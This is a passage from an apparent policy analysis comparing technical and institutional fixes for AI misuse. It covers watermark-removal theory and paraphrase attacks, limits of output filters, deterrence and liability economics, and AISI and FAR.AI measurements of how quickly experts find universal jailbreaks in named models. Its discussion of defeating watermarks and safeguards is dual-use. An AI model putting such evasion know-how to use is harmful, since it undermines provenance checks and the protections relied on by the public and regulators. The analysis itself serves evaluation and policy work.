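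The detector's accuracy then helps the attacker. A usable detector must rarely flag essays that the model did not write, or teachers would accuse innocent students. If it flags at most 10% of such essays, it will also flag the attacker's final essay only about 10% of the time. With a false-positive rate of *f*, the attacker could therefore succeed with a probability close to 1 − *f*. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half of this, because it assumes only that mixing works for essays of at least median quality. For a false-positive rate of 10%, that gives 45%. If mixing also works for nearly all the weaker essays, the figure approaches 90%.

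Some prompts have only one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations in a fixed format. The attacker then can't move from one good answer to another, but the developer can't add a watermark either, because a watermark is hidden in the model's choice among good answers.

The theorem does not limit how long mixing takes, which is its weakest point as a guide to practice. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, then showed language models the result along with two possible starting texts. In all 4,555 tests, the models eventually picked the right one, so the texts had not mixed. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can always connect one good text to another. Turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably produce a muddled story halfway through,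 which a strict quality check would reject.

The best automated quality checker in the study matched human judgements only about 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark about a quarter of the time, or about a tenth after people rejected the texts that had got worse.

This is good evidence that the attack was impractical with the tools they used, but weaker evidence against the theorem's long-run prediction. An attacker doesn't need complete mixing, because an essay can lose its watermark while still resembling the original, as happened in that successful quarter. The checkers are also likely to improve. The best one was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better checkers could make such attacks viable. Zhang and colleagues argued from the start, without a formal proof, that general progress in AI helps the attacker more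 than the defender, since it improves both the changes and the checking.

### What weak watermarks can still do

The theorem doesn't rule out weak watermarks, and other researchers have proved that these can be quite robust. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) presents a watermark that survives even if someone inserts, deletes or replaces a fixed share of the words, choosing the edits to do the most damage. It uses an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over many symbols so that a reader can recover it from a damaged copy. This code also looks random to anyone without the key, so the watermark doesn't noticeably change what the model writes.

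The guarantee depends on a standard cryptographic assumption, a large vocabulary and text that is unpredictable enough. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to more predictable text, but only if an unproved conjecture about codes is true.

These proofs are consistent with the impossibility theorem because Golowich and Moitra limit how much of the text an attacker may change, while the attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* can eventually change all of it. Golowich and Moitra say their watermark is mainly for "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as an editor who polishes an AI-written news article or a student who starts an essay just before the deadline. They point out that a sufficiently motivated attacker could train a model without a watermark.

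So whether a watermark is worth having depends on who is likely to remove it. Developers can use it to keep AI-generated text out of their training data, because most people who post such text have no reason to remove the watermark. It offers little protection against a propaganda agency. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a law can require only weak watermarks.

### Limits on judging a single output

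Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, draw a similar conclusion about filters meant to recognise harmful answers. The part of their argument about software uses Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can determine from the text of every possible program what that program will do. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. But the long struggle to detect computer viruses suggests that the problem is also hard on real ones.

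They also argue that an answer's meaning depends on what its reader knows. If a model can follow instructions to disguise its answer, and only the user knows how to reverse the disguise, then a filter that sees the disguised answer can't distinguish it from a harmless one. To block every answer that might conceal something harmful, the filter would have to block all answers. Even without a disguise, a knowledgeable user can combine individually harmless answers into something the developer would never have allowed.

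The missing context in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example was the attachment. Glukhov and colleagues add that it may also be the model's own answers to other requests. Their worst-case results show that no filter on single outputs can catch everything, but not how many criminals would have the skill to get past a good one. A user who combines harmless parts must already know how they fit together, so the model adds less to that user's abilities than to a novice's. A developer can also refuse to produce text that its filter can't read, though this also denies the text to people with innocent reasons for wanting it.

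Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. This somewhat favours institutional fixes, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's case for judging whole accounts. But a user can also divide requests among several accounts or providers, so that each reviewer sees only harmless parts. A government inspector also has no special procedure for working out what a program will do. An institution can, however, add information from outside the conversation, such as the user's identity and employer.

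### When a penalty deters

The standard economic theory of deterrence comes from Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and fine the company, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from the offence.

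Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by releasing a model without the tests that a law requires. The fine is $50 million, and the authorities catch one offender in ten. The expected fine is $5 million, so the offence still brings an average profit of $5 million. To deter it, the legislature would have to raise the fine above $100 million, or the authorities would have to catch more than one offender in five. Also confiscating the gain would help only a little. The average profit would fall to $4 million, and the authorities would still have to catch more than one offender in six.

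In this simple model, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, and it is much cheaper because it doesn't require more inspectors and courts. But Becker gives reasons why combining enormous fines with very little enforcement can go wrong. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when penalties are very harsh. Some offenders also like taking risks, and they respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that found this pattern. Companies may not behave like the people who commit these crimes, so the studies are weak evidence about AI developers.

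Most laws also cap the fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the €15 million maximum in the EU's marking rules deters only offences worth less than €1.5 million. For big companies, the alternative maximum of 3% of turnover can be much higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which at the same detection rate would deter offences worth up to €30 million. That may still be too little if the gain is a lead over competitors in a fast-growing market. Of the three quantities, the chance of detection is usually the hardest to estimate because nobody has a complete count of the offences that went unnoticed, such as chip smuggling.

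Technical progress can make a rule effective when it would otherwise fail. Suppose the $10 million gain is what the developer saves by not building a safeguard. If researchers publish a version that costs only $4 million to install, the gain from breaking the law falls to $4 million, and the expected fine of $5 million becomes large enough to deter, without any change to the fine or the number of inspectors. This is a reason to fund research into cheaper safeguards even if one expects companies to adopt them only under legal pressure.

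### Liability or regulation

A government can set a standard and check whether companies meet it before harm occurs (regulation), or let victims sue for damages afterwards (liability). *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

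Developers' knowledge is often a reason to prefer liability to regulation for AI. A developer usually knows more than any official about its training data, its test results and the cost of another safeguard, and liability lets it choose the precautions. But an agency that receives classified intelligence about biological weapons, or incident reports from every company, may understand some risks better than any one developer.

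Liability, however, gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that would exceed its ability to pay. Suppose a start-up has $200 million in assets and its model could contribute to a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. A $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of such an attack from 1% to 0.5%, reducing the expected damage to society by $50 million. But the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to buy it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses such cases, where the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Governments can respond by requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they engage in a risky activity, or by regulating the activity directly.

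Developers may also escape lawsuits, because a victim has to discover that AI was involved, find out whose model it was and prove that it caused the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that courts can compensate by increasing the damages. If victims succeed in one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore the incentive to be careful. However, developers are less likely to be able to pay larger damages. A watermark that identifies the generator could make the developer easier to trace, at least when nobody has tried to remove it.

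It is harder to say which system costs less to run. Under liability, the legal system spends money only when harm occurs, while regulators have to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. Shavell (2012) argues that a negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they were careless, is therefore inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. His 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive.

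These considerations support liability when, for example, a company's chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a refund, because the customer knows who is responsible and the company can easily pay. They support regulation for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since no developer could compensate the victims and investigators might never establish which model the attacker used. Sexual deepfakes fall in between, because many victims suffer harm that a court could compensate but often can't identify who made the image.

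Negligence has another weakness for products that spread quickly. A developer that takes the care a court would require pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how many people use the model. If careful development leaves one serious accident per million users, a model that reaches 100 million people may harm about 100 of them, and the developer would owe them nothing. Under strict liability, an injurer pays whether or not it was careless, so the developer would have to take those accidents into account.

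Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that using both systems is generally better than using one, because regulators know too little to set the right standard for every company, and liability fails when injurers escape a lawsuit or can't pay. For AI, a regulator could set a minimum standard for all developers, and liability could give those with unusually risky products a reason to exceed it.

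### The weakest provider

So far each fix has applied to one developer at a time, but an attacker can usually choose among several. Suppose three providers offer models equally useful for a crime. If getting past the safeguards costs $10,000 at two of them and $100 at the third, an attacker who knows this will choose the third and pay $100.

| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Provider D | Attacker's lowest cost |
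| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $10,000 | $10,000 | $100 | – | $100 |
| A improves its safeguards | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $100 | – | $100 |
| A rule requires at least $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | – | $5,000 |
| D opens where the rule doesn't apply | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $100 | $100 |

If provider A makes its safeguards a hundred times harder to defeat, the attacker's cost doesn't change. A rule that raises the worst provider to $5,000 increases that cost fiftyfold, even though it requires nothing more of the two best providers. One new provider that the rule doesn't cover then cancels the whole gain. Golowich and Moitra's attacker, who trains a model without a watermark, is an extreme version of provider D.

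In the example, institutional fixes have an advantage because a minimum standard improves the provider that would not have improved voluntarily. That advantage depends on the standard covering nearly every provider an attacker could use.

Real attackers face more obstacles than the attacker in the table. They may not know which provider has the weakest safeguards, and that provider may have a worse model. If the crime requires something that only providers A and B can do, it costs $10,000 until provider C catches up, and better safeguards at both A and B help until then. Many people who misuse AI also just try the chatbot they already have and give up if it refuses. Better safeguards at a popular provider help against them even if an easier alternative exists.

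The number of attacks prevented also depends on what attackers can afford. Raising the cost from $100 to $5,000 would stop many bored teenagers but perhaps no organised gangs. The example applies only when someone chooses a provider in order to do harm. If the risk is that models accidentally give bad medical advice, the total harm is the sum of the harm from each provider, so an improvement at any one of them reduces it.

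### Rules for when technological fixes succeed

Weinberg's successors have tried to say when a technological fix is likely to work at all. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* in December 2008, which ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presented as guidance for people who decide where to invest in research:

1. The technology should itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution.
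2. People should be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

The blog post *Three rules for technological fixes* recounts their main example, which contrasts childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but their work has improved vaccination much more. A vaccine works much the same in any clinic, and doctors can count how many people fall ill. How well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and educators disagree about how to measure success.

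Watermarks do poorly on the first rule. A watermark shows where a picture came from, but the picture stops deceiving people only if a platform checks for the mark and tells viewers, and the viewers care. Refusal training does better on bomb-making instructions, where withholding the answer is most of the solution, than on phishing emails, where the answer is not the main source of danger. The second rule is easier to satisfy for child sexual abuse material, which almost everyone agrees a model should not produce, than for deceptive political images, because people disagree about which ones are deceptive. The third rule is easier to satisfy because both technologies have a standard core that engineers can keep improving.

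These rules have two gaps as a guide to AI. First, they come from fields where nobody is trying to defeat the fix. A virus can evolve, but it can't deliberately plan a way around a vaccine. A safeguard could therefore satisfy all three rules and still fail against a determined attacker. Second, the rules don't compare technical fixes with institutional ones. Teaching children to read, for example, is a poor candidate for a technological fix, but it is hard for schools too. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules as a first screening step in a wider process of choosing technologies and making policy, which seems about right.

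### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories make fairly definite predictions, and for each one it is possible to say what result would count against it.

1. Watermarks should survive careless handling much better than deliberate removal, and removal should get easier as attackers acquire better models. If a watermark holds up for years against patient attackers with up-to-date tools, mixing is probably too slow for the impossibility theorem to matter.

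2. Reviewing whole accounts should catch skilled misuse that filters on single answers miss. If most real misuse turns out to consist of openly harmful requests, the limits that Glukhov and colleagues describe are mainly of theoretical interest.

3. Companies should comply best where violations are easy to see and they have a lot to lose, and compliance should rise when the authorities begin to impose fines. High compliance with a law that nobody enforces would mean that reputation, habit or pressure from customers is doing work that the deterrence condition ignores.

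4. When leading providers tighten their safeguards, misuse should move to weaker ones, and smugglers should route chips through the countries that check least. If total misuse falls substantially after one large provider acts alone, many attackers are opportunists who don't shop around.

5. Over decades, technical fixes should last longest where they act directly on the harm and nobody is trying to defeat them. Spam filters face opponents who adapt, while car crashes don't adapt to airbags. If spam filters have nevertheless held up about as well as airbags, having an opponent matters less than most of this theory implies.

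## Laboratory tests of watermarks and refusal training

The impossibility theorem does not establish how long it takes to remove a watermark in practice, and no theory predicts how many hours an expert needs to get past a given model's safeguards, so researchers have to measure both. Their experiments mostly test whether a fix withstands skilled and persistent attackers, rather than whether people neglect to use it, because the fix is always on when the test begins.

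### How a detector finds a text watermark

In the simplest watermarking scheme, the one with favoured and disfavoured halves, the detector turns its count of favoured tokens (words or pieces of words) into a score that measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. For a passage of *n* tokens, *G* of them favoured, the score is

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. For a passage of 200 tokens it is about 7, so the count of 130 in the earlier example is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected 100. That score is well above 2.33, the threshold at which a detector wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked passages.

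If a student rewrites half of the passage by hand, the 100 remaining original tokens still include about 65 favoured ones, but the 100 new tokens include only about 50. The expected total is 115 and the expected score is 2.1, just below the threshold, so the detector would catch about two in five such passages.

Longer texts are easier to identify because the score grows with the square root of the length. If a student rewrites half of an 800-token essay, its expected score is 4.2, the same as for an untouched 200-token passage. An untouched 50-token passage scores no higher than a half-rewritten passage of 200 tokens.

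SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses each token through a knockout tournament instead of favouring half the vocabulary. Suppose the next token could be "big" with a probability of 50%, "large" with 30% or "huge" with 20%. The software draws several candidates at these odds and uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to give each one a number. The candidate with the higher number wins each match, and the winner of the tournament goes into the text. A detector with the key recalculates the numbers for every token in a passage and averages them. Marked text has a higher average than unmarked text because each of its tokens won a tournament.

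In the watermark configuration that Google compared with ordinary output on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, the model's token probabilities stay the same, and the key only replaces the random numbers used to pick each token. Any single answer is therefore as good, on average, as one without a watermark. But the key has little effect when the next token is almost certain, as it often is in computer code, because nearly all the candidates are the same.

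### Quality and detection in prose and code

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public SynthID-Text code on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, one from the same random seed and one from a different seed. The difference between the two unwatermarked answers is a fair baseline for judging the watermark's effect.

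For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed. Marked and unmarked text were about equally predictable to a separate model, and a language model used as a judge rated most pairs as ties. Human readers might be more sensitive, but Google's live comparison in Gemini also found no difference in user feedback.

The results for code were slightly worse. The two models attempted 364 programming problems ten times each. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's passed 60.7% of the time with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a small loss that was probably not due to chance.

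Detection was much weaker than these quality results might suggest. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector identified 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, and 100 of them are watermarked model output. It would identify fewer than 60 of those and wrongly suspect about nine of the 900 honest students. Most real essays are longer, which would make detection easier.

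On code, the detector did little better than chance. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, it scored the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told those versions apart. Most of the programs were also short. Nemecek and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring AI output to be detectable in code as much as in prose. A company can therefore install the watermark in good faith and still produce code that nobody can identify as AI-generated.

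The weak signal in prose is partly a design choice. An unedited 200-token passage with the strong mark in the worked example would exceed the 1% threshold about 98% of the time. SynthID-Text has a setting that produces a stronger signal by altering the model's odds, but companies that compete on quality have little reason to use it. A regulator could require a stronger mark, and the debate would then be over how much quality users should give up. At present a regulator would struggle even to find out what companies do, because according to Nemecek and colleagues, none discloses whether it switches the watermark off where the text is highly predictable.

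The experiment tested public code rather than Gemini or Claude, whose users cannot turn the watermark off to make the same comparison. The deployed versions may be easier to detect, especially since Google also distributes a trained detector that the experiment did not use. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort by releasing matched answers with and without the watermark, along with a detector that outputs its score instead of only a verdict.

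Other questions need an institution to answer them. If a company gave each customer a separate watermark key, it could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched, and no outsider could tell from the text that the company was using separate keys. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information. An auditor with access to the keys could confirm this, but nobody yet accredits auditors to do it. So even people's willingness to accept a technical fix may depend on this kind of inspection.

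### Paraphrasing and courtroom evidence

Editing a few words usually leaves a text watermark detectable if enough of the original tokens remain. Paraphrasing does more damage because it replaces the word choices that carry the mark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) used a small, freely available language model to paraphrase marked texts, and kept only the versions that stayed close to the original meaning. They tested a public version of SynthID-Text and two schemes that count favoured tokens. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 SynthID texts in which it had originally been detected, and from all 141 such texts for the other two schemes.

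The figure of 58 out of 59 is less precise than it sounds. Tamim and Khan generated only 30 texts marked with SynthID, and the detector recognised six of them before any paraphrasing. The 59 cases are different paraphrases of those six, so they are closer to six independent tests than to 59.

The texts were also only 50 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph. For the two counting schemes, Tamim and Khan required a score of at least 4 standard deviations. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a 50-token text needs 40 favoured tokens to reach that score, whereas 34 would be enough at a 1% false-positive rate. The detectors missed 70% and 83% of the untouched texts under these two schemes, probably largely because the passages were very short and the threshold was strict.

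Tamim and Khan cite a larger experiment that strengthens the main finding, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, who tested ten watermarking methods against 12 kinds of attack. The detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every method. These results fit the prediction that watermarks survive careless handling much better than deliberate removal, although someone who translates an article for foreign readers may remove the mark by accident.

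Detection rates for clean SynthID text range from 20% in Tamim and Khan's experiment to 99.8% in Liang and colleagues', with Nemecek and colleagues' findings in between. The rate depends on the length of the text, the model, the settings and how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

Tamim and Khan judged the watermarks by the Daubert criteria, which United States federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The criteria include a known error rate, and an expert witness could not honestly give one for a text of unknown origin that somebody may have edited. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), including a version of a standard typing-practice sentence. A social media company that only wants to add a cautious label can tolerate far more mistakes than a court.

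Tamim and Khan also scored each watermark out of 60 on 12 criteria, such as documentation, repeatability and robustness, and set 40 as the minimum for conditional approval. The scheme with the worst detection rate scored exactly 40. It was well documented and repeatable, but it missed 83% of untouched texts and lost its mark in every paraphrase. Any institution that approves technical fixes by adding up points could approve an ineffective one in the same way. Requiring products to pass a few tests regardless of their total would partly solve this problem. Tamim and Khan included three such tests, but none required the watermark to survive paraphrasing.

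### Watermarks in images

Image watermarks have done much better than text watermarks in published tests. A 200-token text gives the software 200 choices for hiding a signal, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 786,000 numbers that it can adjust slightly. Much of the signal also survives everyday changes such as cropping or compression.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google watermarks its AI-generated images. One neural network adds the watermark to the finished image, so Google can use the system with any image generator. A second network detects the watermark. Google trains the two together to make the watermark detectable after edits while limiting how visibly it changes the image.

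The published results are for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. Google's researchers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday edits, including rotation, filters, added text and combinations of these. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marked images. When the researchers used the harshest setting for each edit, it found 99.72%, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven rival systems. Google chose the edits and trained its own system to withstand a wide range of changes, so the comparison may favor SynthID-O. Even so, its detection rates leave little doubt that the mark survives everyday edits.

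At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a company that checked a billion unmarked photographs would wrongly label about a million of them as AI-generated. Google suggests letting the detector abstain in doubtful cases, which reduces false alarms but leaves more marked images unclassified.

Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible, and say they focused on making important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. They list forgery as a threat alongside deliberate removal, since someone could discredit a genuine photograph by adding a watermark that identifies it as synthetic.

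Part of the defence is institutional. An attacker with unlimited use of the detector can keep checking whether an attempt at removal has worked, so Google can restrict how many checks a person makes or keep parts of the system for trusted customers. The EU's requirement that companies make a detector available has the opposite effect, since a service that helps a newspaper check a photograph can also help a forger. The requirement still has a purpose, because a watermark protects people only if someone can read it. But the law's goals of open detection and robust marks conflict to some extent, and officials will have to decide how much access to require.

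### How long experts take to defeat safeguards

Testers measure refusal training and a model's other safeguards by how hard they are to get past. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. A single harmful answer matters less, because a serious project such as building a weapon requires many such answers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks leading companies' models and helps the companies fix the weaknesses it finds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the newer system's.

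This is progress, but the two times measure different things. The expert defeated the older system with a publicly known technique, so the 10 minutes excludes the time someone else spent discovering it. For the newer system, the expert had to invent an attack. If that attack leaked before the company fixed the weakness, the next person might also need only minutes. A developer's protection therefore depends partly on how fast it learns about new attacks and responds, which takes staff and procedures as well as engineering.

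The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also overgeneralises the 40-fold figure by describing it as an improvement "between model generations". The figure compares only two systems, which AISI does not name, and two are too few to establish a trend.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these attacks, the models answered harmful questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards. The time an attack took varied widely by model and type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team's work at AISI, Xander Davies said the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests but only about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies called time a rough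 measure, and a novice would presumably need much longer than his team.

Better safeguards do not seem to come automatically with better models. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment, for example in separate monitoring software and additional training. AISI adds that a company's choice of which products to protect with its best techniques also matters.

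If that is right, the quality of a technical fix is largely a business decision, and safeguards will not necessarily improve as models get cleverer. AISI's results suggest that a rule about safeguards could make a large difference at companies that invest little in them, because some recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. The rule would make less difference at the companies that already invest most, where the limit is what engineers know how to do.

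More recent attacks suggest that strong safeguards still delay experts by hours rather than weeks. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies reported for requests outside biology, but the model was different and the requests may have been easier or harder.

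AISI expects safeguards to gain time, as Weinberg hoped technological fixes would, but not to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, and in late 2025 open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model has an ability that could help an attacker, safeguards on closed models matter much less. How useful the delay is depends on whether institutions use it, for example whether hospitals repair their software and governments prepare for attacks.

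### The cost of an attack at four companies

AISI rarely identifies the models it defeats, so customers and regulators can't use its results to compare companies. FAR.AI names the models it tests. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026 with 1,500 attacks assembled from mostly public techniques. A computer combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

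The researchers used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one of these domains. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests first and used the full set only for attacks that did well.

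| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5, compared with more than three in four of the expert's attacks. The expert's advantage was greater against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone who did would probably succeed more often.

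The prices are estimates of what it costs to search for jailbreaks with FAR.AI's own tools, and an attacker would first have to build or obtain something similar. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its summary of the results, that these aren't market prices. The $14,000 figure, unlike the $58 one, is an estimate of the least that a successful search would probably cost, because the researchers never found a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. Failed attempts can only put an upper limit on how common successful attacks are. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, a statistician can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed, but not that none would. FAR.AI used this general kind of statistical reasoning to make its estimate.

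A different approach might be cheaper. FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, and attacks that adapt to a model's responses can be more effective against well-defended models. This may help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two models, while AISI, whose experts invent new attacks when known ones fail, had found one in every system it tested up to late 2025. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the six hours AISI spent on ChatGPT would cost $1,200. The model and the test were different, but the gap is a reason not to treat $14,000 as the price of defeating a well-protected system.

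Software graded the answers, and FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of the grades. The software missed about 24% of the successful attacks and counted about 2% of the unsuccessful ones as successes, so the totals in the table are more likely to be too low than too high. The staff weren't weapons specialists. They looked for instructions that were specific, relevant and seemed usable, but did not establish that the instructions would work. The leaderboard therefore measures how easily people can get forbidden answers, not how much harm those answers would enable. In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, access to a language model made no clear difference to their success.

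Newer versions are not always better protected. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests to Grok 4.3, but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. A regulator who had certified the older version, or tested only biological requests, would have misjudged the new one.

FAR.AI also proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on these tests. Under it, no known or easily discoverable attack of the kinds the standard covers should reliably produce harmful assistance with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. The standard requires only protection that other developers have already achieved with publicly described methods. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails does not have state-of-the-art safeguards, though one that passes may still be insecure.

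The Minimal Standard is a sensible design for an institutional fix because it uses the best companies' products as evidence of what the others could do. A rule that demanded perfect safeguards would be impossible to satisfy, and one that asked for "appropriate" safeguards would be hard to enforce. Governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard, as FAR.AI suggests. It would need frequent revision, because a company could learn to block the listed techniques without becoming much safer against new ones. FAR.AI says it will update the list.

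The standard's other weakness is that it ignores innocent users whose requests are refused. The leaderboard ranks models only by how they handle harmful requests, so a model that refused every chemistry question would do very well. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to relying on the model because stopping harm can mean refusing many legitimate requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts as well as how easily attackers get past them. A rule based only on how easily attackers get past safeguards would encourage companies to refuse too much.

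### The missing test for institutions

GovAI's report also notes that current evaluations largely test safeguards in the model itself and don't cover access controls or monitoring after release. Suppose a company's model is easy to jailbreak, but its staff close an account after 20 suspicious requests. The company would do badly on a leaderboard that counts successful attacks, even if few criminals could use its product for long. Another company might do well on the test and then offer business customers the same model with weaker safeguards.

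No laboratory can test a law the way FAR.AI tested these models. A researcher can send 1,000 attacks to a chatbot and count how many succeed, but can't run a labelling law 1,000 times with different forgers, inspectors and judges. Researchers could rehearse parts of the law, such as having officials identify unlabelled images, but the officials would know it was an exercise and the forgers would have nothing to gain. The law's effect depends on what people do over several years when money and reputations are at stake.

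Technical fixes have exact, published failure rates that critics can quote, while most institutional fixes have none. This biases comparisons between them. A reader who sees that a jailbreak cost $58 may conclude that a law is stronger, merely because nobody has measured the cost of defeating the law. The bias can also favour technical fixes, because a company can advertise a detection rate of 99.98% and a regulator has no comparable figure.

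The safeguards that do best in laboratory tests also protect only the product tested. An attacker who fails with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, and if that model is good enough for the purpose, the difficulty of the attack depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards, as in the earlier example of three companies. FAR.AI tested only closed models. AISI found that experts could defeat open-weight models about as quickly as the least protected closed ones, and once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't repair their copies.

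## Field audits of AI labels before and after labelling laws

Laboratory tests start with a marked file and a detector, but most people never use a detector. When they see a picture on social media, a watermark or signed metadata helps them only if the platform turns it into a visible label. To test whether platforms do this, auditors make pictures and videos with popular AI tools, post them and count the labels that appear.

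Suppose someone uses a phone app to make a fake photograph of a flooded town and posts it on Instagram. The app may not mark the image as AI-generated. If it does so with metadata, a crop or a screenshot can remove the metadata before the upload. Instagram may ignore a mark that is still there, and if it does add a label, a viewer may overlook or misunderstand it.

These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of AI pictures carry a mark, 70% of the marks survive until upload, platforms label 50% of the pictures that still have one, and 60% of viewers notice the label. A viewer would then notice a label on an AI picture about 17% of the time. A law that made every generator mark its pictures would raise this to 21%, and a law that made platforms label every marked picture they received would raise it to 34%. The audits show large losses at both the generator and the platform.

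### Generators before the laws applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each one for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata and for any watermark that has a public detector, and read each company's documentation.

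Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) used a machine-readable mark. Only four (8%) automatically put a visible label on deepfakes. Another five had a visible label that users could switch off or pay to remove. The 38% figure is generous, since five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures and most of the others relied on metadata. But it could also be too low, because a company might use a watermark it never disclosed.

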